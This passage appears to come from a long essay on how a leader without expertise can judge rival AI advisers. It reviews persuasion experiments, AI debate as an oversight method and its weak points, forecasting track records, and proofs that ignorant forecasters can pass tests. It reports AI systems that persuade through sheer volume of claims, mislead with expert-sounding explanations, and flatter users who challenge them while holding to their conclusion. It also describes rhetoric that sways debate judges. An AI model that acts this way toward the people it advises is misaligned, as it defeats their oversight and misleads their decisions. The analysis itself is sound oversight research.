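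The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them, but this didn't significantly improve their results. Unconstrained AI systems wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters.

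The explanation seems to be the number of claims. The unconstrained systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed ones made about 12. Across the groups in the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners barely noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. If the leader is like these listeners, a long and detailed case will impress her about equally whether its details are true or false.

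A leader's situation differs from that of these listeners in ways that favour her. They were paid survey participants who heard one side with nobody to contradict it, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, but that won't help her if she has to decide in three weeks.

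Policy questions have no agreed right answers, so this experiment can't show whether people were persuaded of something false. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, used questions with right answers. They showed more than 200 people answers from an AI system, some correct with an honest explanation and others wrong with an explanation written to make the error convincing. Participants reported nearly the same trust in both. The most effective misleading explanations resembled expert advice, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and the kind of reasoning usual in the field. They didn't need flattery or emotion. People were easier to mislead on hard tasks, and easier to mislead in fact-heavy fields such as medicine and business than in mathematics or law. How inspectors detect a training run is a hard, fact-heavy question, so people are probably easier to mislead about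 that too.

### When the novice questions the adviser

A careful leader would challenge the explanation, and Goldman's indirect route depends on her or someone else doing so. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied Boston Consulting Group consultants who challenged GPT-4 while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Dylan Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model added statistics that supported it. If they persisted, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be more careful, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user.

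The consultants could learn very little about clothing brands from GPT-4's replies, which were evidence that it tends to have an answer. By Goldman's sign, though, GPT-4 would win this exchange, because it had a reply to everything.

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the study's size as 244 consultants, so the 72 may be only those who challenged the model. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have a correct answer, in which case there is nothing wrong with defending one's view. The model's age limits what the study shows about current systems, but the possible lack of a correct answer makes the study more relevant to strategic advice. If nobody can say which brand was the right one, neither the consultant nor the leader can tell whether the model is defending a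 good recommendation or a mistake.

### When the novice could check and doesn't

So far, the leader has been unable to check the esoteric parts of the advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could check the advice, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five, and anyone who can add can confirm this.

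In their first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. A third of them worked alone and got 45.8 per cent right. The others could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer, with a short rationale, to others. These participants scored 71.0 per cent when the chatbot was set to be right, but only 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong, well below the people who worked alone. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by about 12 points, even though roughly half of its answers were wrong.

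Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". In a later experiment, paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done didn't remove it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

The result is less damning than it sounds, because chatbots are normally right about easy puzzles, so believing them is usually sensible, and the participants had no warning that this one was wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. But the experiment does count against the hope that a leader will use the direct route whenever she can. She could read the clause on latecomers in ten minutes, but she may not if an adviser has already summarised it fluently.

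### Two AI systems before a judge

Levy's objection had an exception: a real expert might hold her own if she were also a skilled debater. Two copies of the same AI system are equally skilled debaters, and a proposal for supervising AI, known as debate, relies on this. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Someone poses a question with two candidate answers, and each copy defends one of them.
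2. The copies present arguments and attack each other's, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and picks an answer.
4. If the purpose is training, the developer rewards the copy that the judge chose.

The hope is that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws. The judge then only needs to recognise a flaw when the opponent points it out. The recognition regress denies that she can recognise a flaw she couldn't have found herself.

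Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges did worse with consultancy than with debate. When the judges were people, many of their mistakes came from the adviser obscuring relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with more capable lone advisers and became less accurate as a result. These experiments are harsh on single advisers, since a commercial system is presumably right more than half the time, but a leader who consults only one system is closer to consultancy than to debate.

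*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results on debate, which depended on whether the debaters had a text the judge couldn't read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues gave the debaters such a text and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy. The same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks and found that, when the debaters had no hidden text, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

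Debaters can quote a hidden text, and the judge can take a quotation as a fact without understanding the subject. This turns part of an esoteric dispute into an exoteric one. For example, if one debater claims that a character in a story was at home on Tuesday, the other can quote the sentence that puts him on a train that day.

Later studies used questions closer to public life. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after reading a debate or hearing from one adviser. Among those who started with mainstream views, 22.9 per cent switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after hearing one adviser, compared with 8.6 per cent after reading a debate. People who stayed wrong also tended to become more confident with a lone adviser.

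Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words, without access to any hidden text. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but advice from a single adviser did not improve it. The five human experiments had 507 participants.

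That is a real gain, but more than two in five judges still chose the false statement about a settled matter of fact. The researchers also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. Their statistical test gives that rise a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of a benefit. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, although that fall could be due to chance. A leader therefore can't assume that a cheaper AI system would referee the debate better than she would.

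Rhetoric can also sway people who judge a debate. Liu and colleagues built debates from four detective stories with known culprits. Both debaters could use all the evidence but could not invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use a tactic such as needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or heavy repetition of its opening frame. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. No single tactic had a significant effect.

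Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so their figure is higher than unfiltered rewrites would produce. But a developer could run the same filter, and so could a debater that had learned during training what wins. The researchers also manipulated only one side at a time. If both sides used the same tricks, some of the effect might cancel out, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

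More rounds of debate may help a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train a model, and a weakened judge gained more from an extra turn of rebuttal than a standard judge. With that turn, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the accuracy of training under the standard judge with one turn fewer. But every method of this type seems to fail when the difference in ability is large enough. A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, discussed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), compared several ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best when the gap in skill was the same, but all the methods became less successful as the stronger system improved.

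### Which parts of a strategic question suit a debate

The leader can stage a debate immediately by giving each adviser the other's recommendation. Whether she should expect to learn from it depends on how closely her question resembles the ones in the experiments.

The clearest successes came where the debaters had facts that the judge lacked and could prove them by quotation. The treaty question meets this condition only in part. Debaters can quote the agreement and possibly published trials of inspection methods, but no quotation can prove what a rival government will do in two years. Accurate quotations can also mislead, so the leader has to rely on the opposing debater to supply missing context and on someone in her office to check both sides' quotations against the source.

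The experimental questions also had agreed answers, which the researchers needed to score the judges, and the argument for debate assumes that one side is defending the truth. "Sign now or wait" has no agreed answer. The best choice may be a third one, such as signing with a reservation about split training runs, and debaters assigned to the two original positions have no reason to mention it. Part of the disagreement may also be about how much economic loss to accept for safety, and there may be no fact an opponent could expose to settle that.

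For debate to help, the debaters also have to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to a 2026 study that Carro and colleagues cite. Opus 4.5 clearly knew more than most people about the history of supersonic airliners, but it is much less clear that any AI system knows more than an experienced head of government about how other governments behave.

So the leader would do better to break the question into smaller ones that have answers, such as "Has any published trial detected a training run split across four sites?" and "Do the signatories reopen the rules after two years?" Either adviser can win the first by producing the report. She can also limit each adviser to a few short replies, with a source for every claim. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that short, slow replies remove most of an AI system's persuasive advantage over people. They didn't test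 whether listeners then judge better, but an unanswered objection is easier to notice in a short reply than in a long one.

Suppose the debate goes well and both advisers agree that no trial has yet detected a split run. They still disagree about how soon one will. The sign-now adviser expects it within a year, the wait adviser thinks it will take five, and neither can quote a document to support its forecast.

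## Judging an adviser by its past predictions

If an adviser predicts whether a published trial will detect a split training run within a year, anyone who follows the trials can check the prediction when the year is up. Goldman thought a record of such predictions might be the best evidence a novice can get. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. The claim was esoteric in 2000, when ordinary people could only guess whether it was true, but it will become exoteric on the day itself, when anyone in Santa Fe will know. If someone's claims of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that this person has information or a method that most people lack, without needing to understand the method.

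The same reasoning applies to repairs. Most people can't say what will fix a broken air-conditioning system, but they can feel whether the room gets cooler after a repair. Goldman adds that luck is an unlikely explanation for a correct answer when a question has many possible answers. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a sequence of steps that worked among countless sequences that didn't, so a single success was strong evidence of expertise. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, because a guesser has an even chance of being right. An adviser would need to answer ten yes-or-no questions correctly in a row to provide as much evidence as one correct choice from 1,024 options.

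Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. A leader with two AI advisers is better off, since she can ask both the same questions and keep the answers.

### Scoring a forecast

Advisers often give probabilities, and a 70 per cent forecast isn't simply right or wrong. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is (p − y)². A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

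Suppose the adviser that recommends signing now gives a 70 per cent chance that a trial will detect a split run within a year, while the adviser that recommends waiting gives 10 per cent. If a trial detects one, they score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If none does, they score 0.49 and 0.01.

An adviser does best under this rule by stating its real estimate. If it thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance and says so, it will score 0.21 on average. If it says 100 per cent to sound decisive, it will average a worse 0.30, because it scores 1 the three times in ten that the event doesn't happen. Counting right and wrong calls gives no such incentive, since forecasts of 51 and 99 per cent both count as "yes".

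A leader can compare two Brier scores only if both advisers answered the same questions. An adviser that gives 5 per cent to events that happen one time in twenty will average 0.0475, while an equally well-calibrated adviser that gives 70 per cent to events that happen seven times in ten will average 0.21. Average scores can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* with an invented set of 100 questions, half of them toss-ups and half about events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but guesses at the toss-ups averages 0.125. One who has no special insight into the rare events but is somewhat better at the toss-ups averages about 0.1 and so ranks higher, though a leader who mainly worries about a catastrophe would want the first forecaster.

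Evaluators also measure calibration, which is how closely an adviser's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an adviser is well calibrated, events that it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

### What a leader can score in strategic advice

A recommendation to sign an agreement now rests on forecasts, for example that two rival states will sign by the end of the year, or that the signatories won't reopen the inspection rules for two years. The leader can score these forecasts but not the recommendation itself, because she never sees what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

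Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work well, that is evidence that the mechanic is good at replacing pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. You could ask how often your friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but your friends may drive differently. Similarly, an adviser might predict rival governments' actions very accurately and still be wrong about whether to sign an agreement.

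Conditional forecasts bear more directly on the leader's decision. She might ask how likely the rivals are to sign if she signs now, and how likely they are to sign if she waits. But she can score only one of the two answers, because only one of the conditions will come true.

AI systems also seem to do worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a test the institute ran about a year earlier in which the difference was significant. The researchers expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters.

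Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show the leader what signing would cause. For example, governments may tend to sign when relations with their rivals are already good. A forecast that her rivals will probably sign if she does could then be accurate even if her signature would have no effect on them.

### How many predictions it takes

Suppose an adviser makes only yes-or-no calls, and the leader wants to know whether it does better than a coin. She might want a test that a coin would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time and that an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time would pass about 80 per cent of the time. Both pass rates are common standards in statistics. To meet them, she needs about 37 calls with known outcomes and a pass mark of 24 correct.

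A leader needs many predictions with known outcomes to tell two decent advisers apart. If one is right 70 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, and they answer separate sets of questions, she needs about 280 such predictions from each. If they answer the same questions, and one is right and the other wrong on only a fifth of them, about 120 questions are enough.

Leaders make too few strategic decisions to judge an adviser by those alone. A leader who makes ten in a four-year term would take almost fifteen years to make 37 and 112 years to make 280, and someone would still have to determine which ones had been right. A useful record therefore has to come from smaller forecasts.

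A leader who must decide soon can still learn something from a short record. Suppose one adviser is right 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and each answers 20 separate questions. The better adviser will have the higher score about 70 per cent of the time, the weaker one will have it about 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise they will tie. Choosing the adviser with the better record is therefore sensible but still risky.

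### How AI forecasters compare with people

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus launched FutureEval, a continuing comparison of AI and human forecasters (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead then, but the company projected that AI systems could overtake its wider community of users by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

For the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, on 5 September. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had drawn level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on ForecastBench, the institute's regularly updated set of questions.

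Level here means that the researchers found no statistically reliable difference. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) makes this point and compares the recent tournaments to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head contests. The newsletter's author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has no obvious reason to play down the results.

A tournament is also likely to overstate its winner's skill. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who picks one side of a 50-50 election and answers every related question as if that side had won. This forecaster does very badly half the time and very well the other half, and so is more likely to come first than one who gives honest probabilities. The winner of a 2022 contest said he had planned his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was correct. Luck is less likely to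 explain three AI systems finishing in the top five than one, although systems built on similar models may be lucky at the same time.

Trading profits can mislead for the same reason. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the size of the top returns partly reflects how many people were trading.

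Still, the evidence suggests that by autumn 2026 the best AI systems could forecast near-term public events about as well as the best people. The strongest are specialised systems, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them, so a leader who asks an ordinary chatbot isn't getting forecasts from the winner of the Metaculus Cup. Governments have started to buy such forecasts. The company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

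### Language models as judges of business strategy

Business strategy is closer to the leader's problem, but much of the research on it doesn't compare AI judgements with what happened later. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) had a language model score 138 business plans from a start-up competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with those of the investors who judged the competition, so the model and the investors agreed to some extent, but they could have made the same mistakes. In a second experiment, 250 people with investment experience rated plans partly written by GPT-3.5 slightly higher than the entrepreneurs' own, by 0.14 standard deviations. That is evidence of how well AI-written plans impress investors, not of how well the businesses would do.

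*Beyond Black Boxes* describes an experiment in which experts rated the strategies of 976 managers. Highly educated managers became more confident with AI help, but their strategies didn't improve.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested predictions against real outcomes. In autumn 2025 they chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. They gave AI models and people the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words each and asked which projects would raise the most. They deposited the predictions in a public archive before the results were known, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

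The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79 per cent of the possible pairs of projects in the right order. The 346 managers got 56 per cent right, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The researchers also recruited three investors with MBA training. The best of them got 67 per cent right, according to the results section, and the worst about 52 per cent. All three had strong credentials, so a client choosing between them by CV could easily have hired the one who did no better than chance.

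Which adviser did best also depended on the measure. The projects raised between $10 and almost $482,000, and a few of them received most of the money. The managers' five favourites raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful projects. The best investor's favourites raised only 50 per cent as much, even though that investor had ordered the pairs better than the managers. A leader who cares mainly about one or two very large choices could pick the wrong adviser by looking at overall accuracy.

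Thirty projects are also a small sample. When Csaszar and colleagues tested the AI models on 26 other projects, the strongest models generally did well again, but the correlation between the models' rankings in the two tests was only 0.54. These choices were not much like a treaty either, because the results came within weeks and the predictions did not have to allow for competitors changing their plans in response, whereas rival states will react to whatever the leader does.

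### Testing a model on the past

Because outcomes take so long to arrive, researchers and companies often test a model on past events. They restrict it to information from before a certain date and ask about something that has happened since. Forecasting start-ups also rerun their systems on old questions to find out which instructions work best. Such tests are impossible with a human expert, who can't forget what has happened since the cutoff date. But a model may also have information from after that date, a problem known as leakage.

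Sometimes a test question reveals its own answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", which was a sensible question in 2021. If a tester in 2025 uses only questions that have already been settled, the answer to this one has to be no, because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, needed no real forecasting for this kind of reason.

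Search tools cause leakage too. The researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result dated January mentioned the prize, which wasn't announced until October. Models may also know about events after the official end of their training data. A version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its cutoff was later, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. They acknowledge that it could have guessed, since by October newspapers were already discussing a visit.

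A model can also match human forecasters by finding their published forecasts and repeating them. This is harmless if many people have made forecasts on the leader's question, but few will have forecast whether inspectors can detect a split run.

The leader can guard against most of this without technical knowledge. She can ask whether the company published the forecasts before the events, as Csaszar and colleagues did, and have someone check the dates. If the company offers only a reconstruction of what its system would have said, she should give that evidence much less weight.

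### A record that belongs to an older version

A diplomat with a twenty-year record is still the same person, even if his judgement has changed, but the AI system that made the past predictions may no longer be available.

Newer models usually forecast better than older ones, so an old record may understate how well a current model forecasts. But a familiar brand name is not a reliable guide. In the Kickstarter tournament, GPT-5 Nano did substantially worse than the other versions of GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got very different results from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that companies usually build a forecaster by adding a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a long research process. If a company changes the scaffold or the model, past results may no longer show how well the system forecasts.

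### From short questions to long-range judgement

Most tournament questions have answers within months. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away. Skill therefore lets people predict further ahead, but 300 days is still short compared with how long a treaty lasts.

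The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were little better than chance and worse than those made by simple statistical rules. He later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, argues that people can develop reliable intuitions only if their environment has regular patterns and they get enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. The two agreed on this although Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement and Klein for studying what experienced firefighters and others do well. Long-range political forecasting lacks both conditions. An AI system can practise on far more cases than a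 person, but its feedback comes from questions that have already been settled, and practice doesn't help if there is no pattern to learn.

The choice of test questions also matters. Paleka and colleagues found that about half of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from one database of armed conflicts. These questions were typically about whether violence in a region would increase. A system could do well on them by extending recent trends and still be poor at predicting how a government will respond to a new kind of agreement.

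A leader may have to wait many years for a relevant score, as an example on Astral Codex Ten shows. A system built by the company FutureSearch took about five minutes to estimate a 7 per cent chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Nobody can score that forecast for fourteen years. According to the system's explanation, the country also doesn't monitor colds well enough to confirm such a fall easily.

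### Asking thousands of questions

One large advantage of AI advisers over human ones is that they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. A human expert might need years to produce 280 resolved forecasts, while an AI system can answer 280 questions in a day.

This gives the leader a way round two of the obstacles. Early in her three weeks, her staff could ask both systems 300 questions about events due in the next fortnight, such as votes, official announcements and diplomatic meetings. The systems couldn't find the answers in old data, because the events wouldn't have happened yet. The test would also measure the same versions that were advising her. But it would make the problem of transfer worse, because she would be using two-week forecasts to judge advice about the next ten years.

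The 300 questions would also give her less information if one event affected many of them. For example, if they came in 30 groups of ten, and the correlation between results within a group was 0.3, they would give her about as much information as 81 independent questions. That is more than the 37 she needs to tell a 70 per cent adviser from a coin, but far too few to tell it reliably from a 60 per cent adviser.

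### When everyone listens to the best record

In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang argues that even perfect records can mislead. In her computer simulation, agents representing scientists try to work out how often a coin lands heads, choosing from six possible rates between 0 and 100 per cent in steps of 20. In each round, every agent tosses the coin once and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, with some random error. It then combines its updated beliefs with the opinions of the agents who have the best records.

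Huang gives each agent three random settings:

- c, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on its own evidence;
- b, between 0 and 0.2, sets the size of its random errors;
- m, between 0.05 and 0.5, is the share of the community it listens to, starting with the best record.

The agent's new belief in each possibility is c times its own updated belief plus (1 − c) times its informants' average belief. Its record is the average Brier score of its predictions of every toss so far. The records are accurate, and every agent can see all of them.

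Huang averaged 600 runs of 100 tosses and compared the results with a version in which agents saw the records but relied only on their own tosses. Agents who listened to the best performers were less accurate on average, and standing in their community was a much less reliable sign of accuracy.

She explains that after a few tosses, some agents have good records by chance, and others adopt their mistakes. Everyone's beliefs soon become similar, and then it is hard to tell the agents apart, even from long records. For example, if the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, an agent that predicts 70 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.2100, and one that predicts 72 per cent has an expected score of 0.2104. It would take about 13,000 tosses to tell them apart by the standards used earlier.

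Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when agents waited until the 51st toss before listening to anyone. It improved only modestly when half of them chose informants at random, because those agents sometimes listened to poor performers.

Huang's simulation is very simple. Its agents gather evidence as well as listen to each other, and their opinions influence one another. A leader who only reads advisers' records doesn't make the advisers more alike. Huang also describes a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman with a much more hopeful result, in which agents slowly learn whom to consult and how many others to trust. Her own result is a warning about what can happen, but it doesn't show how often it does.

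AI advisers' track records could become more similar if the advisers learned from one another. If one system won an early forecasting tournament, other companies might copy its methods, and their models might find its published forecasts through a search engine. A leader comparing the advisers' records would then have less basis for choosing among them. An early lead based on 30 or 40 questions would be a poor reason to copy a system.

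### When people dispute the result

Scoring past predictions also requires agreement about what happened. Levy points out that people often disagree about this when they most need expert advice. Death is one of the easiest outcomes to measure, yet researchers still dispute how the 2008 recession affected mortality. One study linked the recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in wealthy countries. Other research suggests that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. If experts can't agree whether a past prediction about deaths was right, a novice has little hope of scoring it.

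Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this trouble by choosing questions with clear answers and writing down beforehand how to settle them. The leader can do the same. People would argue about the answer to "Will the agreement make the world safer?" but probably not about the answer to "Will a named laboratory publish a successful test on a run split across four sites by 1 October 2027?" Questions can still be settled wrongly. Paleka and colleagues mention an error rate of 1 to 5 per cent when researchers used an AI search tool to settle questions, which seems tolerable in a long series of forecasts.

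Written rules don't answer Levy's further objection, that people also dispute which successes are relevant. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they argued over whether epidemiologists or economists were better placed to advise on lockdowns. One of the leader's advisers may have the better record on inspection technology and the other on the behaviour of rival governments. She would have to decide which subject matters more for the treaty, and that is part of the question she wanted help with.

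She can at least choose the questions before she sees any scores, so that neither company can argue afterwards for the ones its system got right. Her staff might write forty questions about arms control and ask both companies to accept them. But if most of the forty are about rare events, an adviser that knows nothing about arms control could get most of them right by always answering no.

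## Whether an adviser who knows nothing could pass a forecasting test

Always answering no to questions about rare events is a crude trick, but an adviser that states probabilities can do something similar. Suppose the leader's staff ask forty questions about arms control, and four of the events happen. An adviser that gave every event a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, because a tenth of them happened. So is an adviser that gave 80 per cent to five events, four of which happened, and zero to the other 35. Calibration therefore can't distinguish the two advisers, although the second has a better Brier score (0.02 against 0.09, where lower is better).

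The adviser that always said 10 per cent had to know how common such events are. Since the 1990s, economists and mathematicians have studied whether an adviser could pass a forecasting test without knowing even that.

### Looking calibrated without any knowledge

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with an easy test. The tester compares the average forecast with the share of events that happened, and rejects the forecaster if the two still differ noticeably after many questions. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass by saying 50 per cent on the first question, then 100 per cent whenever the previous event happened and 0 whenever it didn't. Its errors alternate between too high and too low, so the sum of its forecasts, counting 100 per cent as 1, is never more than 0.5 away from the number of events that happened. After 100 questions, its average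 forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency.

A proper calibration test checks each stated probability separately, and this forecaster can fail it badly. If the answers alternate between yes and no, it will say 100 per cent before every no. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass this test too, by choosing its forecasts partly at random.

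A method that Foster published the following year works roughly like this. The forecaster announces only round figures, such as 0, 10 and 20 per cent, and records how often the events happened for each figure. Suppose it has announced 30 per cent twenty times and nine of those events happened, three more than expected. It has also announced 40 per cent twenty times and five happened, three fewer than expected. It then tosses a coin to decide which of the two figures to announce next. If the event happens, either the excess at 30 grows by 0.7 or the shortage at 40 shrinks by 0.6. If it doesn't happen, either the excess shrinks by 0.3 or the shortage grows by 0.4. Either way, the combined error grows by only 0.05 on average, and with steps of one point instead of ten it would grow by 0.005.

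The forecaster can always find two neighbouring figures like these, because events can't happen too rarely for a forecast of 0 or too often for a forecast of 100. It doesn't need to know what the questions are about.

### The general result

A leader might respond with a stricter test, such as rejecting any adviser with a Brier score above 0.20. But some events may be as unpredictable as coin tosses. An adviser who knew everything knowable about them would say 50 per cent each time, score 0.25 and fail. If the leader relaxes the limit to let that adviser through, an adviser who knows nothing can also pass by saying 50 per cent every time.

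Olszewski and Sandroni prove that this happens with a very large class of tests. By a true expert they mean someone who knows the actual probability of each event, given everything that has happened so far. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. Whatever process produces the events, a true expert is very likely to pass.
2. The test rejects an adviser only on the basis of the outcomes so far and the forecasts up to that point, and not on what the adviser would have predicted later.
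3. The adviser knows how the test works, or at least how likely the tester is to use each of several tests.

If a test meets these conditions and passes true experts at least 95 per cent of the time, an adviser who knows nothing can use a random strategy that passes at least 94.9 per cent of the time, no matter what happens. The adviser can make the gap as small as they like, and collecting more data doesn't help the tester.

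Alvaro Sandroni proved a narrower version in 2003, for tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended the result to tests that judge an infinitely long record. Its proof requires only that the test be a Borel function, a technical condition that any test a government would use meets.

### Why an ignorant adviser can pass

The proof treats forecasting as a game and uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. If that player knew how often his opponent showed heads, he could win at least half the time by always showing the opponent's more frequent side. By the minimax theorem, he can guarantee the same result without this knowledge, and he does so by tossing his own coin.

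In the forecasting game, the forecaster plays against nature, which chooses the events, and wins by passing the test. If nature had to announce its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them as its forecasts. It would then be a true expert, and by the first condition it would have a 95 per cent chance of passing. The minimax theorem implies that some random way of choosing forecasts gives the forecaster almost the same chance when nature announces nothing. An ignorant forecaster is therefore likely to pass because the test is designed to pass true experts.

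Much of the mathematical work goes into showing that the minimax theorem still holds when the players have infinitely many strategies. Shmaya's proof shows that a winning strategy exists but not how to find one, whereas Foster's method for calibration gives steps that anyone could follow.

### Ways to make the test harder

A tester can escape the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. She could require the adviser to state its whole theory in advance, including predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after". *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test of this kind that an ignorant adviser can't be sure of passing. But Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, show that such an adviser can avoid rejection for any period it fixes beforehand, which could include a leader's entire four-year term.

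The leader could also keep the scoring rule secret until the forecasts are in. For any strategy an ignorant adviser might use, some test would almost certainly catch it if events went a certain way.

Suppose a leader pays a company for its forecasts and fines it if they fail a test that meets the second condition. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if every informed adviser would find the contract worth accepting, so would an ignorant one, however large the fine. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) gives a more hopeful result for experts who can acquire information after signing. Being able to learn makes the contract more valuable to them, which leaves room for terms that charlatans would refuse.

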